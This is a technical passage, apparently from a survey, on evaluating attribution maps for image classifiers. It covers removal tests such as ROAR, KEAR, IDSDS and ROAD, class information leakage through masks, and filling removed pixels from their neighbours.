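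Fine-tuning saves time and keeps the tested model closer to the one that the maps explain. KAFT-C leaves all the earlier layers unchanged, so the model can't learn to use features that it didn't use before.

Hooker and colleagues dismissed the keep test because most methods scored within a narrow range. Cai and colleagues reply in an extended version of their paper (2025) that the comparison was unfair. They argue that ROAR seemed to separate the methods well because the sign issue affected some methods, which had signed scores, but not SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad. In the ImageNet table above, Integrated Gradients beats VarGrad by 17 percentage points in the keep test but loses to it by 58 in ROAR.

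Cai and colleagues ran the tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (a set of somewhat larger photographs), using a different network for each. The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
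| STL-10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| MNIST, KEAR (higher is better) | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| STL-10, KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |

All three methods did worse than random in ROAR, as in the original study. ROAR ranked Integrated Gradients last of the three on MNIST, second on CIFAR-10 and first on STL-10, while KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C ranked Integrated Gradients first on all three datasets. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was only 0.41 points under KEAR, less than the spread between repeated runs, but almost 8 points under KAFT-C.

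The removal test |RAFT-C| gave weaker support. On CIFAR-10, with 90% of the pixels gone, no method did better than random.

On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined KAFT-C and |RAFT-C| into one score, the area between their two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.50, against 9.58 for SmoothGrad and 2.84 for gradient saliency. On SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients scored only 3.31, against 14.43 for SmoothGrad, and both of its curves were close to those for random removal. A version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise along the path from the baseline to the image scored highest on both networks, at about 30.

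They offer two explanations for the collapse. The model's output may be flat along most of the path, so that the average gradient mostly reflects a stretch where the output barely changes, or the effects of different pixels may cancel. For example, with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two inputs equal. The gradient is zero at every point, so both inputs score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the path off this line, which would explain why the noisy version did well.

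### Whether Integrated Gradients should win

Before reporting any results, Cai and colleagues say they expect Integrated Gradients to rank first, SmoothGrad second and gradient saliency third. They treat ROAR's failure to produce this order as a sign of distortion, and KEAR's success as a sign that KEAR works. But the theory behind Integrated Gradients consists mostly of axioms, which don't guarantee that it finds the pixels a network relies on better than SmoothGrad does. In the 2019 study of network pruning, the same kind of ROAR result was treated as evidence against Integrated Gradients.

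Cai and colleagues blamed the test when Integrated Gradients lost under ROAR, but blamed the method when it lost under their own tests on SwinT. They had some separate evidence against the method, because its maps for SwinT often gave high scores to uninformative parts of the image. Still, they can't use an expected ranking to validate a test if they set that ranking aside whenever the test contradicts it. The sign issue is a sounder reason to doubt ROAR, since it would arise regardless of which method is better.

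Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because these experiments filled the removed pixels with the method's own baseline value. It therefore always gives a score of zero to pixels that already match the fill. For a white digit on a black background, with black as both baseline and fill, the whole background scores zero, so the pixels that Integrated Gradients keeps are nearly all ink. Gradient saliency may rank some background pixels highly, but keeping them preserves nothing because the fill is also black. Integrated Gradients would gain from this even if the model did rely on the blank space, as the model of Bach and colleagues did when it told a "3" from an "8".

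Gradient times Input has a similar built-in advantage when the fill is zero, and on ResNet-50 it scored 13.04, far above plain gradient saliency. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that methods with a baseline are better, but the match between baseline and fill could produce the same result. They defend the match by arguing that such a method's scores only have meaning relative to its baseline, so a different fill would bias the test against it.

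The keep tests also share a weakness with ROAR. The map determines which pixels remain, so the pattern they form may reveal the class even if their values do not. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls this class information leakage. It makes a method look worse than it is in ROAR and better than it is in a keep test.

### Training on deletions that ignore the map

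A model can be trained on altered images without using a saliency map to choose the alterations. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide each image into 16 square patches and fine-tune a trained network on ImageNet, with one randomly chosen patch set to zero in half of the images. They then compute the maps for this fine-tuned network and test them on the same network, whereas ROAR computes them for one model and tests them on another. The same fine-tuned network is used for every attribution method.

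For each test image, they delete the 16 patches one at a time and record how far the raw score of the correct class drops. They also add up the attribution scores within each patch. Their measure, the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over all $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{n,m} \big\rangle,\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)}) \big\rangle\Big)$$

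Here $A_{n,m}$ is the total attribution in patch $m$ of image $n$, $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch, $f$ is the raw score, $r$ is Spearman's correlation and the angle brackets list the values for all patches. For example, if the drops in score for four patches are 5, 2, 1 and 0 and the attribution totals are 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, the map reverses the order of the second and third patches, and the correlation is 0.8.

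The gaps can't leak the class, because the patch removed from each training image is chosen at random. The information that the mask $M$ gives about the class $C$ is $H(M) - H(M \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the mask minus the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. If the mask is independent of the class, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. During the test, every patch of every image is removed in turn, so the position of the gap again gives no information about the class.

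The proportion of intact images is also the same in training and in the test, at one half. The test compares each intact image with 16 damaged versions, which amounts to using the intact image 16 times.

Hesse and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had substantially changed the network's behavior. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images went from 76.12% to 76.92%. The probability it gave to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older network. Fine-tuning had a larger effect when they deleted the most damaging patch from each image, raising accuracy from 41.94% to 53.97%. Some of that gain may come from relying less on any single patch, in which case the maps describe a slightly different way of classifying images from the original network's.

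The rankings were stable. Five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds gave rankings that correlated at 0.996 or more. When the zeros were replaced in both training and testing, the new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.99 for random values and 0.96 for blur. Cutting the image into 4 patches instead of 16 lowered the correlation to 0.93, and using 64 lowered it to 0.90. But with 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together for the test to separate them well.

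These figures describe rankings averaged over the whole ImageNet evaluation set, so they don't show how stable the ranking is for a single image. The scores were low. Integrated Gradients with random noise as its baseline, the best method that works on any network, reached 0.255 on ResNet-50. It beat the version with a baseline of zeros (0.196), even though zeros also filled the deleted patches. Matching the baseline to the fill therefore doesn't always give a method the best score.

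Hesse and colleagues ran the same test on the original network to see what fine-tuning contributed. The two rankings correlated at 0.89, but the top method changed. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline scored 0.261. With fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored 0.236 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.255. Distribution shift thus affected the result even with one patch missing, though far less than when Hooker and colleagues erased 90% of an image.

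IDSDS and ROAR both train the model on altered images but rank attribution methods very differently for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so such training doesn't by itself settle which methods are best. In ROAR, where lower accuracy is better, removing 90% of the pixels by Integrated Gradients left an accuracy of 68.20%, compared with 29.41% for its SmoothGrad-squared version. In IDSDS, where higher scores are better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.196 and the SmoothGrad-squared version 0.075. Ignoring the signs of the attributions helped Integrated Gradients in ROAR but lowered its IDSDS score from 0.196 to 0.111. IDSDS rewards correct signs because deleting a patch that counts against the class raises the class score. In ROAR, negative pixels that stay in the image can help the retrained model.

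IDSDS's main limitation is that it doesn't measure how patches work together. If a photograph contains two dogs, deleting either one may hardly change the score for "dog", because the other is enough. A map that marks both dogs as important would then be rated poorly, even though the model would fail if both were deleted. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation because, they argue, every explanation simplifies the model and no single degree of simplification is correct.

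The same limit favours models that treat patches separately. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image, scored 0.797, more than three times the score of any method on ResNet-50. The test is also coarse, because each of the 16 patches in a 224-by-224-pixel image is 56 pixels wide, and rearranging a map's scores within a patch doesn't affect the result.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) allows larger and more varied gaps while still using one model for all attribution methods. It fine-tunes the model on images with random pixels or patches missing, up to a fixed share of the image. The test then removes a random part of the region that a map marks as important, up to the same share of the image. If the limit were 10% and a map marked 40% of the image, the test would remove at most a quarter of the marked region at a time. This keeps the amount removed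 within the range the model saw in training. The test images match the training images less exactly than in IDSDS, because the test gaps all fall inside the marked region, while the training gaps could fall anywhere in the image.

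## The view that the shape of the removed region gives the class away

Retraining gets a model used to gaps, but it also lets the model learn from where the gaps are. Suppose a faithful map marks all the pixels of a bird and the evaluator paints them grey, leaving a grey silhouette. A model trained on thousands of such images can learn to identify the class from the silhouette, so its accuracy will stay high even though every pixel of the bird is gone. This is called class information leakage, and Rong and colleagues think it may cause much of the disagreement between removal tests. They treat the mask, the binary pattern of removed and remaining pixels, as a separate source of information about the class.

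### How the class gets into the mask

A mask can reveal the class even if its shape doesn't look like anything, because the map comes from a network that saw the whole image. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case with L2X, a method that trains a selector network to pick a few pixels from each image and, together with it, a predictor network to classify the image from those pixels alone. When the selector could pick only one pixel per image on the MNIST digits, the predictor was still right 96.0% of the time. No single pixel holds that much evidence, so the selector had in effect classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues prove that one pixel is enough for such a code if the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes (MNIST has 784 pixels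 and ten classes).

To detect these codes, they trained another classifier, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. EVAL-X never saw the selector's choices during training, so it couldn't learn the codes. The table compares L2X with INVASE, which is similar, and with their own method, REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random selections.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
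|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A classifier that hadn't learned the code was thus little more accurate on L2X's selections than a random guess among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues warned that the retrained model in ROAR could learn such codes.

Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients have no selector trained to help a predictor, so they aren't trained to encode the class in the mask. But *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that most popular methods explain the score of one class, and that the map changes with that class. If the evaluator computes each map for the image's true label, the mask can contain information about the label that the image lacks. Computing the map for the predicted class prevents this, since the prediction depends only on the image. The mask can still pass on whatever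 the network extracted from the image about the label, which is nearly everything if the network is accurate.

How much class information the masks carry into the filled inputs also depends on the task. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested several methods on artificial data whose labels follow logical rules. The masks from Integrated Gradients and a few other methods rarely carried information on simple datasets, but did so consistently when the label depended on an exclusive-or, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds.

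### Information and accuracy

Rong and colleagues measure all this with entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. For the class $C$, in bits, it is

$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

Two equally likely classes give 1 bit, and ten give about 3.3. The conditional entropy $H(C \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains, on average, for someone who has seen $X$. Mutual information is the reduction:

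$$I(X;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid X)$$

If $X$ determines which of two classes is correct in half of all cases and gives no information about it in the other half, the remaining uncertainty and the mutual information are both 0.5 bits.

Removal tests with retraining record accuracy, not bits, so the analysis needs a link between the two. For two equally likely classes, the accuracy of the best possible classifier lies between two bounds:

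$$\frac{I(X;C)+1}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{Acc} \;\le\; H_2^{-1}\big(1 - I(X;C)\big)$$

Here $H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and $H_2^{-1}(h)$ is the $p$ between 0.5 and 1 whose entropy is $h$. The upper bound is a form of Fano's inequality, which *Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks* (2021) states as a lower bound on the error rate.

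Both bounds are 50% with 0 bits and 100% with 1 bit. With 0.5 bits they are 75% and about 89%. The lower figure applies when half the images determine the class and the classifier has to guess on the rest, so it is right on all of the first half and on half of the second. The upper figure applies when the classifier is about 89% confident on every image.

More information therefore usually means higher accuracy. But with 0.4 bits the best accuracy can be as high as 85%, which is above the minimum for 0.5 bits. When two attribution methods get similar scores, accuracy may rank them differently than information would. The bounds also describe an ideal classifier, and a trained network may do worse.

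### Splitting the outcome into parts

The retrained model receives only the filled image, $x'$. It can learn $I(x';C)$, the mutual information between that image and the class, so this quantity represents the outcome of the test. Rong and colleagues split it into parts with an identity that is simple to derive.

Imagine an observer who receives both the filled image and the mask $M$. The observer ends up with the same total information about the class whichever arrives first:

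$$I(C;M) + I(C;x' \mid M) \;=\; I(C;x') + I(C;M \mid x')$$

On the left, the mask comes first, and the second term is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask. On the right, the image comes first and the mask adds the rest. Moving the last term to the other side gives

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

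Rong and colleagues want to measure feature information, which is what the pixel values reveal about the class beyond what the mask reveals. Mask information is what the pattern of gaps reveals by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled image. If the mitigator is large, the filled image hides most of what the mask shows about the class. Leakage occurs when the mask information exceeds the mitigator, because the difference raises the outcome.

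The evaluator can't do much about the mask information, which comes from the map, but can change the mitigator by choosing a different fill. At one extreme is what Rong and colleagues call invertible imputation, where both the mask and the remaining pixel values can be worked out from the filled image. A fill colour that never occurs in real images has this property. Seeing the filled image then leaves no uncertainty about the mask, so $H(M \mid x') = 0$. A mask that the observer already knows can't add anything:

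$$0 = H(M \mid x') \;\ge\; I(C;M \mid x') \;\ge\; 0$$

The mitigator is zero, and all the mask information counts toward the outcome.

The opposite is minimally revealing imputation. It has two conditions: among images of the same class, the filled image gives no information about the mask, $I(x';M \mid C) = 0$, and over all images it gives almost none, $I(x';M) \approx 0$. The amount of leakage can be rewritten in terms of these two quantities, because the information that three variables share is the same whichever one is taken as given:

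$$I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x') \;=\; I(x';M) - I(x';M \mid C) \;\approx\; 0$$

The mitigator then cancels the mask information, and the outcome is close to the feature information alone.

### Left or right

Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classes that differ only in whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. Suppose that the classes are equally likely and that a faithful map leads the evaluator to remove exactly the object's pixels. The gap is on the left in one class and on the right in the other, so the mask carries 1 bit. Once the mask is known, the rest of the image adds nothing, and the feature information is 0. The outcome then depends entirely on the fill:

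| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recognisable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Recognisable in half the images | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| Ideal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

An ideal fill makes the gap look like any other patch of background, so the retrained model can do no better than chance. If the fill is recognisable, the model can predict the class just from which side the gap is on.

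Under MoRF, where low accuracy is good, the recognisable fill keeps accuracy at 100% and gives this faithful map the worst possible score. A map that marked the same strip of empty background in every image would get the same score, because the object would still be visible.

Under LeRF, where high accuracy is good, leakage can give a high score to a map that identifies no important pixels. Rong and colleagues describe a map that ranks pixels so that they are removed from the top down for one class and from the bottom up for the other. A retrained model can infer the class from the position of the blank area, so the map gets the best possible score. The same map can leak under both removal orders, because a mask and its negative contain the same information.

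The left-or-right example also exposes a weakness in the identity. Suppose the evaluator removes the background, keeps the object and uses an ideal fill. The retrained model classifies every image correctly from the object's pixels. But the mask also gives the object's position, so someone who knows the mask learns nothing more about the class from the image. The feature information is 0, the mask information is 1 bit and the mitigator is 0. The identity therefore attributes the whole outcome to the mask, even though the model didn't need it.

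The identity can't separate the two sources when both reveal the class, and no fill can fix this. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that the filled image and the mask must share some information if both depend on the class, so their condition requires only a value near zero. When both reveal a lot about the class, even a value near zero is impossible. A large mask term and a small mitigator therefore show that a retrained model could have used the mask, but not that it did.

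### Masks without pictures

To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each used alone or combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad. Mutual information takes too much computation for whole images, so they trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on the binary masks alone and measured its accuracy instead. On the masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80%. The same type of network reached about 85% on the full images, and guessing would give 10%.

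To check whether the mask could be recovered from a filled image, they then trained a small network with three convolutional layers to label each pixel as original or filled, and tested it on images with randomly chosen pixels removed. The network made almost no errors when the fill was a fixed value, the dataset mean. Fixed-value imputation is therefore close to invertible, and the mitigator must be close to zero.

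Rong and colleagues conclude that the mask information is almost as high as the outcome of the test, and that the pixel values contribute little to that outcome. The first conclusion is well supported, but these two experiments don't establish the second, because the masks and the remaining pixels may both reveal the class.

Their retraining results indicate this more directly. The table shows the retrained model's accuracy for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The second fill estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, which makes the gaps much harder to find.

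| Pixels removed | Dataset mean | Estimate from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 69.7% |
| 30% | 75.6% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 60.4% |

With the mean fill, accuracy hardly changed as the share of pixels removed rose from 10% to 50%. Leakage would explain this, because a larger gap can reveal the class just as well as a smaller one. Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels to make them harder to see lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points over most of the range, which is enough to change a ranking when methods score close together. The model still kept most of its accuracy, either because this fill reveals much of the mask or because the remaining pixels were enough to identify the class.

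Under LeRF, changing the fill made no difference to this method, whose accuracy with half the pixels removed was 81.3% with either fill. With the mean fill, it had ranked last of the four Integrated Gradients variants in MoRF and first in LeRF. Leakage can explain why it came last in MoRF, but there is little sign that leakage helped it come first in LeRF.

The table also shows that the available information only sets an upper limit on accuracy, which a trained model may not reach. With the mean fill, a perfect learner could recover the mask and so do at least as well on the filled images as on the masks alone. But the retrained model never got above 76% in MoRF, while the network that saw only masks got close to 80%.

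The mask and negatively scored pixels both help keep accuracy high after retraining. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* describes the problem with these pixels as a sign issue. Even a perfect fill would leave them in place.

### Keeping the class out of the mask

Evaluators can prevent leakage by hiding the mask or by using masks unrelated to the class, as Hesse and colleagues do with randomly chosen patches. They warn that this second protection can fail if the evaluator deletes segments that follow the contents of the image, because a segment's outline may reveal the class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses models with a planted backdoor, meaning that a known alteration to an image triggers a chosen output. It replaces the marked pixels of an altered image with the corresponding pixels from the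 clean original, which should leave little or no trace of the mask.

EVAL-X, which trains on random masks, exposed L2X's one-pixel code, but a method can score well on it and still encode the class in its choice of inputs. Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, formally define explanations that encode the class this way. They prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X always ranks explanations without such a code above explanations with one, and they propose a new score, STRIPE-X, that does.

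### Tests that do not retrain

Leakage in this sense requires a model that can learn which masks go with which class. The original network in an ordinary deletion test can't have learned that a gap on the left means one class and a gap on the right another. In the MoRF test above, with half the pixels replaced by the mean, the original network classified 14.7% of the images correctly, against 75.0% for the retrained one. Hesse and colleagues' comparison of evaluation protocols lists leakage as a fault of ROAR but not applicable to deletion without retraining.

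Some researchers also apply the argument to tests that don't retrain the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives leakage through the shape of the removed pixels as a reason to supplement ordinary insertion and deletion tests with ROAD, which also leaves the model fixed. A fixed network can react to a removed region that resembles a familiar object, like the oval patch that Petsiuk and colleagues feared would pass for a balloon. This problem is narrower than leakage in a retrained model, which can learn to use any pattern that goes with the class.

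The reversals that Tomsett and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 came from a network that they never retrained, so learned leakage can't explain them. It also can't easily explain one result from Rong and colleagues. With the neighbour-based fill, the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. If learning from masks were the main cause of the disagreement, hiding the masks should have helped far less when no model could learn from them. The fill also makes the altered images look more like real photographs, and this smaller distribution shift may have improved the agreement for the original network.

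## Filling removed pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues wanted a way to fill in removed pixels that a network could not easily recognise, that ran quickly on a whole dataset, and that had few settings to choose. A generative network can produce convincing patches, but it needs training and tuning first. They chose a simpler method, noisy linear imputation, which works because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between neighbouring pixel values is 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones.

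### How the fill works

The method assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_p = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D} x_q + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in G} x_q$$

Here $x_p$ is the missing pixel, $D$ is the set of its four direct neighbours (above, below, left and right), and $G$ is the set of its four diagonal ones.

Each diagonal neighbour gets half the weight of a direct neighbour because it is two steps away on the pixel grid instead of one. The eight weights add up to 1.

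Suppose one pixel is missing from a grey image whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its direct neighbours are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and its diagonal neighbours are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each group adds up to 2.4, so the estimate is 2.4/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.6.

When two adjacent pixels are missing, each estimate depends on the other. In this example, $a$ and $b$ are missing from an area that brightens steadily from left to right:

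$$\begin{matrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & a & b & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.6 & 0.8 \end{matrix}$$

Putting in the known values gives one equation for each missing pixel:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.4+0.4+0.2+b) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.2+0.6+0.2+0.6) = 0.3 + \tfrac{b}{6}$$

$$b = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.6+0.6+0.8+a) + \tfrac{1}{12}(0.4+0.8+0.4+0.8) \approx 0.533 + \tfrac{a}{6}$$

The solution is $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, which continues the gradient exactly. If the original image had a black dot in the removed pixels, the fill would erase it, because the surrounding pixels contain no information about it. The fill uses only the remaining pixels, whereas a blurred copy of the original image still contains some of the information the evaluator meant to remove.

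Larger gaps work the same way. Removing 90% of a 32-by-32 image leaves about 922 unknowns and as many equations. Each equation involves at most nine of the unknowns, so the system is sparse (nearly all its coefficients are zero) and a computer can solve it quickly. Leemann (2022), one of the method's inventors, released code that uses the same coefficients for every colour channel. At the border of the image, where pixels have fewer neighbours, the code scales up the weights of the neighbours that exist. For example, a pixel on an edge gets 1/4 of each of its three direct neighbours and 1/8 of each of its two diagonal ones.

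The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every filled pixel. Without the noise, a retrained network could easily find the filled pixels. A single convolutional filter can subtract the weighted average of the neighbours from each pixel, and the result would be exactly zero wherever a pixel had been filled.

The added noise doesn't completely hide the filled pixels. Before it is added, each filled pixel's brightness falls within the range of the known pixels around the gap, so a large gap becomes a smooth patch that may be easy to spot among feathers or leaves. Rong and colleagues tested the new images on the same kind of small network that had found mean-filled pixels almost without error. It made far more mistakes, but fewer than it would have made with an ideal fill. However, they removed pixels at random in this test, and a saliency map often marks whole regions,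 whose removal leaves larger and smoother patches.

### Whether the two orders agree

For their main experiment, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 84.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used the same eight attribution methods as in their study of masks, four versions each of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They removed 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, in both orders and with both fills. Each time, they measured the accuracy of the original network and of a new one trained on the altered images. They ran the experiment five times, ranked the methods at each percentage of pixels removed, and correlated the rankings from different tests.

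The table shows how the four versions of Integrated Gradients ranked with retraining, when up to half the pixels were removed.

| Fill and order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean, MoRF | Plain | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | SmoothGrad |
| Dataset mean, LeRF | SmoothGrad | Plain | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
| Neighbours, MoRF | SmoothGrad | Plain | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
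| Neighbours, LeRF | SmoothGrad | Plain | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |

The MoRF and LeRF rankings had a correlation of −0.4 with the mean fill and were identical with the neighbour fill. Changing the fill affected only the MoRF ranking, where SmoothGrad moved from last place to first.

Across all eight methods, the correlation between MoRF and LeRF rose from about zero to about 0.6, with or without retraining. Rong and colleagues also report the correlations for pairs of tests with different fills, which show where the improvement came from:

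| Fill in MoRF | Fill in LeRF | Correlation with retraining | Correlation without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neighbours | Mean | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Mean | Neighbours | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Neighbours | Neighbours | 0.61 | 0.58 |

With retraining, most of the gain came from changing the fill in MoRF. This fits the theory of class information leakage, under which a visible gap makes a faithful map look bad in MoRF. Without retraining, changing the fill in either order was enough. The highest agreement, 0.81, came from keeping the old mean fill in MoRF and using the new fill only in LeRF, rather than from making the gaps harder to see in both orders.

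With retraining, the choice of fill changed the MoRF ranking more than the LeRF ranking. The rankings under the two fills correlated at 0.68 for MoRF and 0.87 for LeRF. Without retraining, the fill changed the LeRF ranking more, with correlations of 0.10 for LeRF and 0.43 for MoRF. This difference may reflect two separate problems, leakage in the retrained network and distribution shift in the original one.

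A correlation of about 0.6 is also modest evidence of agreement. In a single comparison of eight methods, unrelated rankings would correlate that strongly about 6% of the time. The eight methods were variants of only two, so the fill was tested on a narrow range of maps. The correlations varied by only about 0.01 between the five runs, so the result is repeatable for these eight methods, but it may not hold for others.

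Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement between MoRF and LeRF might not be desirable. A method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, which would help it more in LeRF than in MoRF.

### Dropping the retraining

The neighbour fill also brought the rankings from the original network close to those from retrained networks. Their correlation rose from 0.15 with the mean fill to 0.84 with the neighbour fill in MoRF, and from 0.09 to 0.94 in LeRF.

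The accuracies help explain this. The table is for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, with half the pixels removed.

| Order and fill | Original network | Retrained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, mean | 14.7% | 75.0% | 60.3 |
| MoRF, neighbours | 45.6% | 67.5% | 21.9 |
| LeRF, mean | 57.6% | 81.3% | 23.8 |
| LeRF, neighbours | 81.0% | 81.3% | 0.3 |

In LeRF with the neighbour fill, the original network did almost as well as one trained on such images, so retraining made little difference. In MoRF, a gap of 22 points remained, though it was only about 6 points for Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad. A gap that differs between methods can change their order, and the correlation with retraining was lower in MoRF than in LeRF.

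Hooker and colleagues retrained the model to rule out errors caused by the fill. If the original network gives nearly the same ranking as a retrained one, an evaluator who only wants the ranking can skip retraining. Rong and colleagues therefore proposed ROAD, which uses the neighbour fill and measures the original model's accuracy. Unlike ROAR, ROAD tests the same model that the maps explain.

Skipping the retraining saves a great deal of time. These are the average times for testing one attribution method on a single graphics card:

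| Test | Fill | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (ROAR) | Mean | 3,903 seconds |
| Retraining | Neighbours | 4,686 seconds |
| No retraining | Mean | 18 seconds |
| No retraining (ROAD) | Neighbours | 33 seconds |

ROAD took less than 1% of the time that ROAR did. At these speeds, testing all eight methods would take about four and a half minutes with ROAD and more than eight and a half hours with ROAR. Solving the equations nearly doubles the time of a test without retraining, but that adds only 15 seconds.

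The correlation of 0.84 is with retrained networks that used the neighbour fill. ROAR uses the mean fill, and its ranking correlated with ROAD's at only 0.66 in MoRF. ROAD should differ from ROAR if the mean fill distorts ROAR, but evaluators then can't expect ROAD to reproduce published ROAR rankings.

The case for skipping retraining doesn't depend on whether MoRF and LeRF agree. If retrained networks ranked the methods one way in MoRF and the opposite way in LeRF, a test without retraining that matched them perfectly would reproduce the contradiction. MoRF and LeRF could also agree perfectly on the original network and both differ from the results after retraining. On CIFAR-10, the evidence that ROAD can replace retraining with the same fill (0.84 and 0.94) is considerably stronger than the evidence that its two orders agree (0.58). On Food-101, a set of larger food photographs, the match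 with retraining largely held up, but the agreement between the two orders did not.

### How researchers use ROAD now

ROAD is available in Quantus, an open-source library of tests for explanations that works with PyTorch and TensorFlow models. Its version of ROAD handles only images and removes pixels only in MoRF order. Quantus also provides the neighbour fill as a separate function for use in other tests. Another package, pytorch-grad-cam, builds on Leemann's code and offers both orders. It records the model's output for a chosen class, averages it over nine shares of pixels removed, from 10 to 90%, and reports half the difference between LeRF and MoRF, so higher scores are better.

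Both packages add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 by default, a tenth of the amount in the original experiments. The smaller amount would make the filled pixels easier for a retrained network to detect. This probably matters less in ROAD, where the network cannot learn what filled pixels look like. Even so, two published ROAD scores may come from different fills.

Combining the orders into one score makes a useless map easy to spot. With half the pixels removed, the original network's accuracy for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was 35 points higher in LeRF than in MoRF. For Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad it was 5 points lower, so the pixels the method ranked least relevant were more useful to the network than those it ranked most relevant. But a combined score hides any disagreement between the orders, because a method that does very well in one and poorly in the other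 can get the same score as one that is average in both.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use a combined score of this kind, averaged over removals of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. On ImageNet, it gave low scores to deliberately useless maps, such as one with random values. They also point out that ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the object 0.9 and the background 0.1 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49, if both rank the pixels in the same order, although the two would look very different to a person. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore combine ROAD with measures of how much of the image the map highlights and how similar the map stays when they recompute it on an image masked by the map itself, both of which depend on the map's values.

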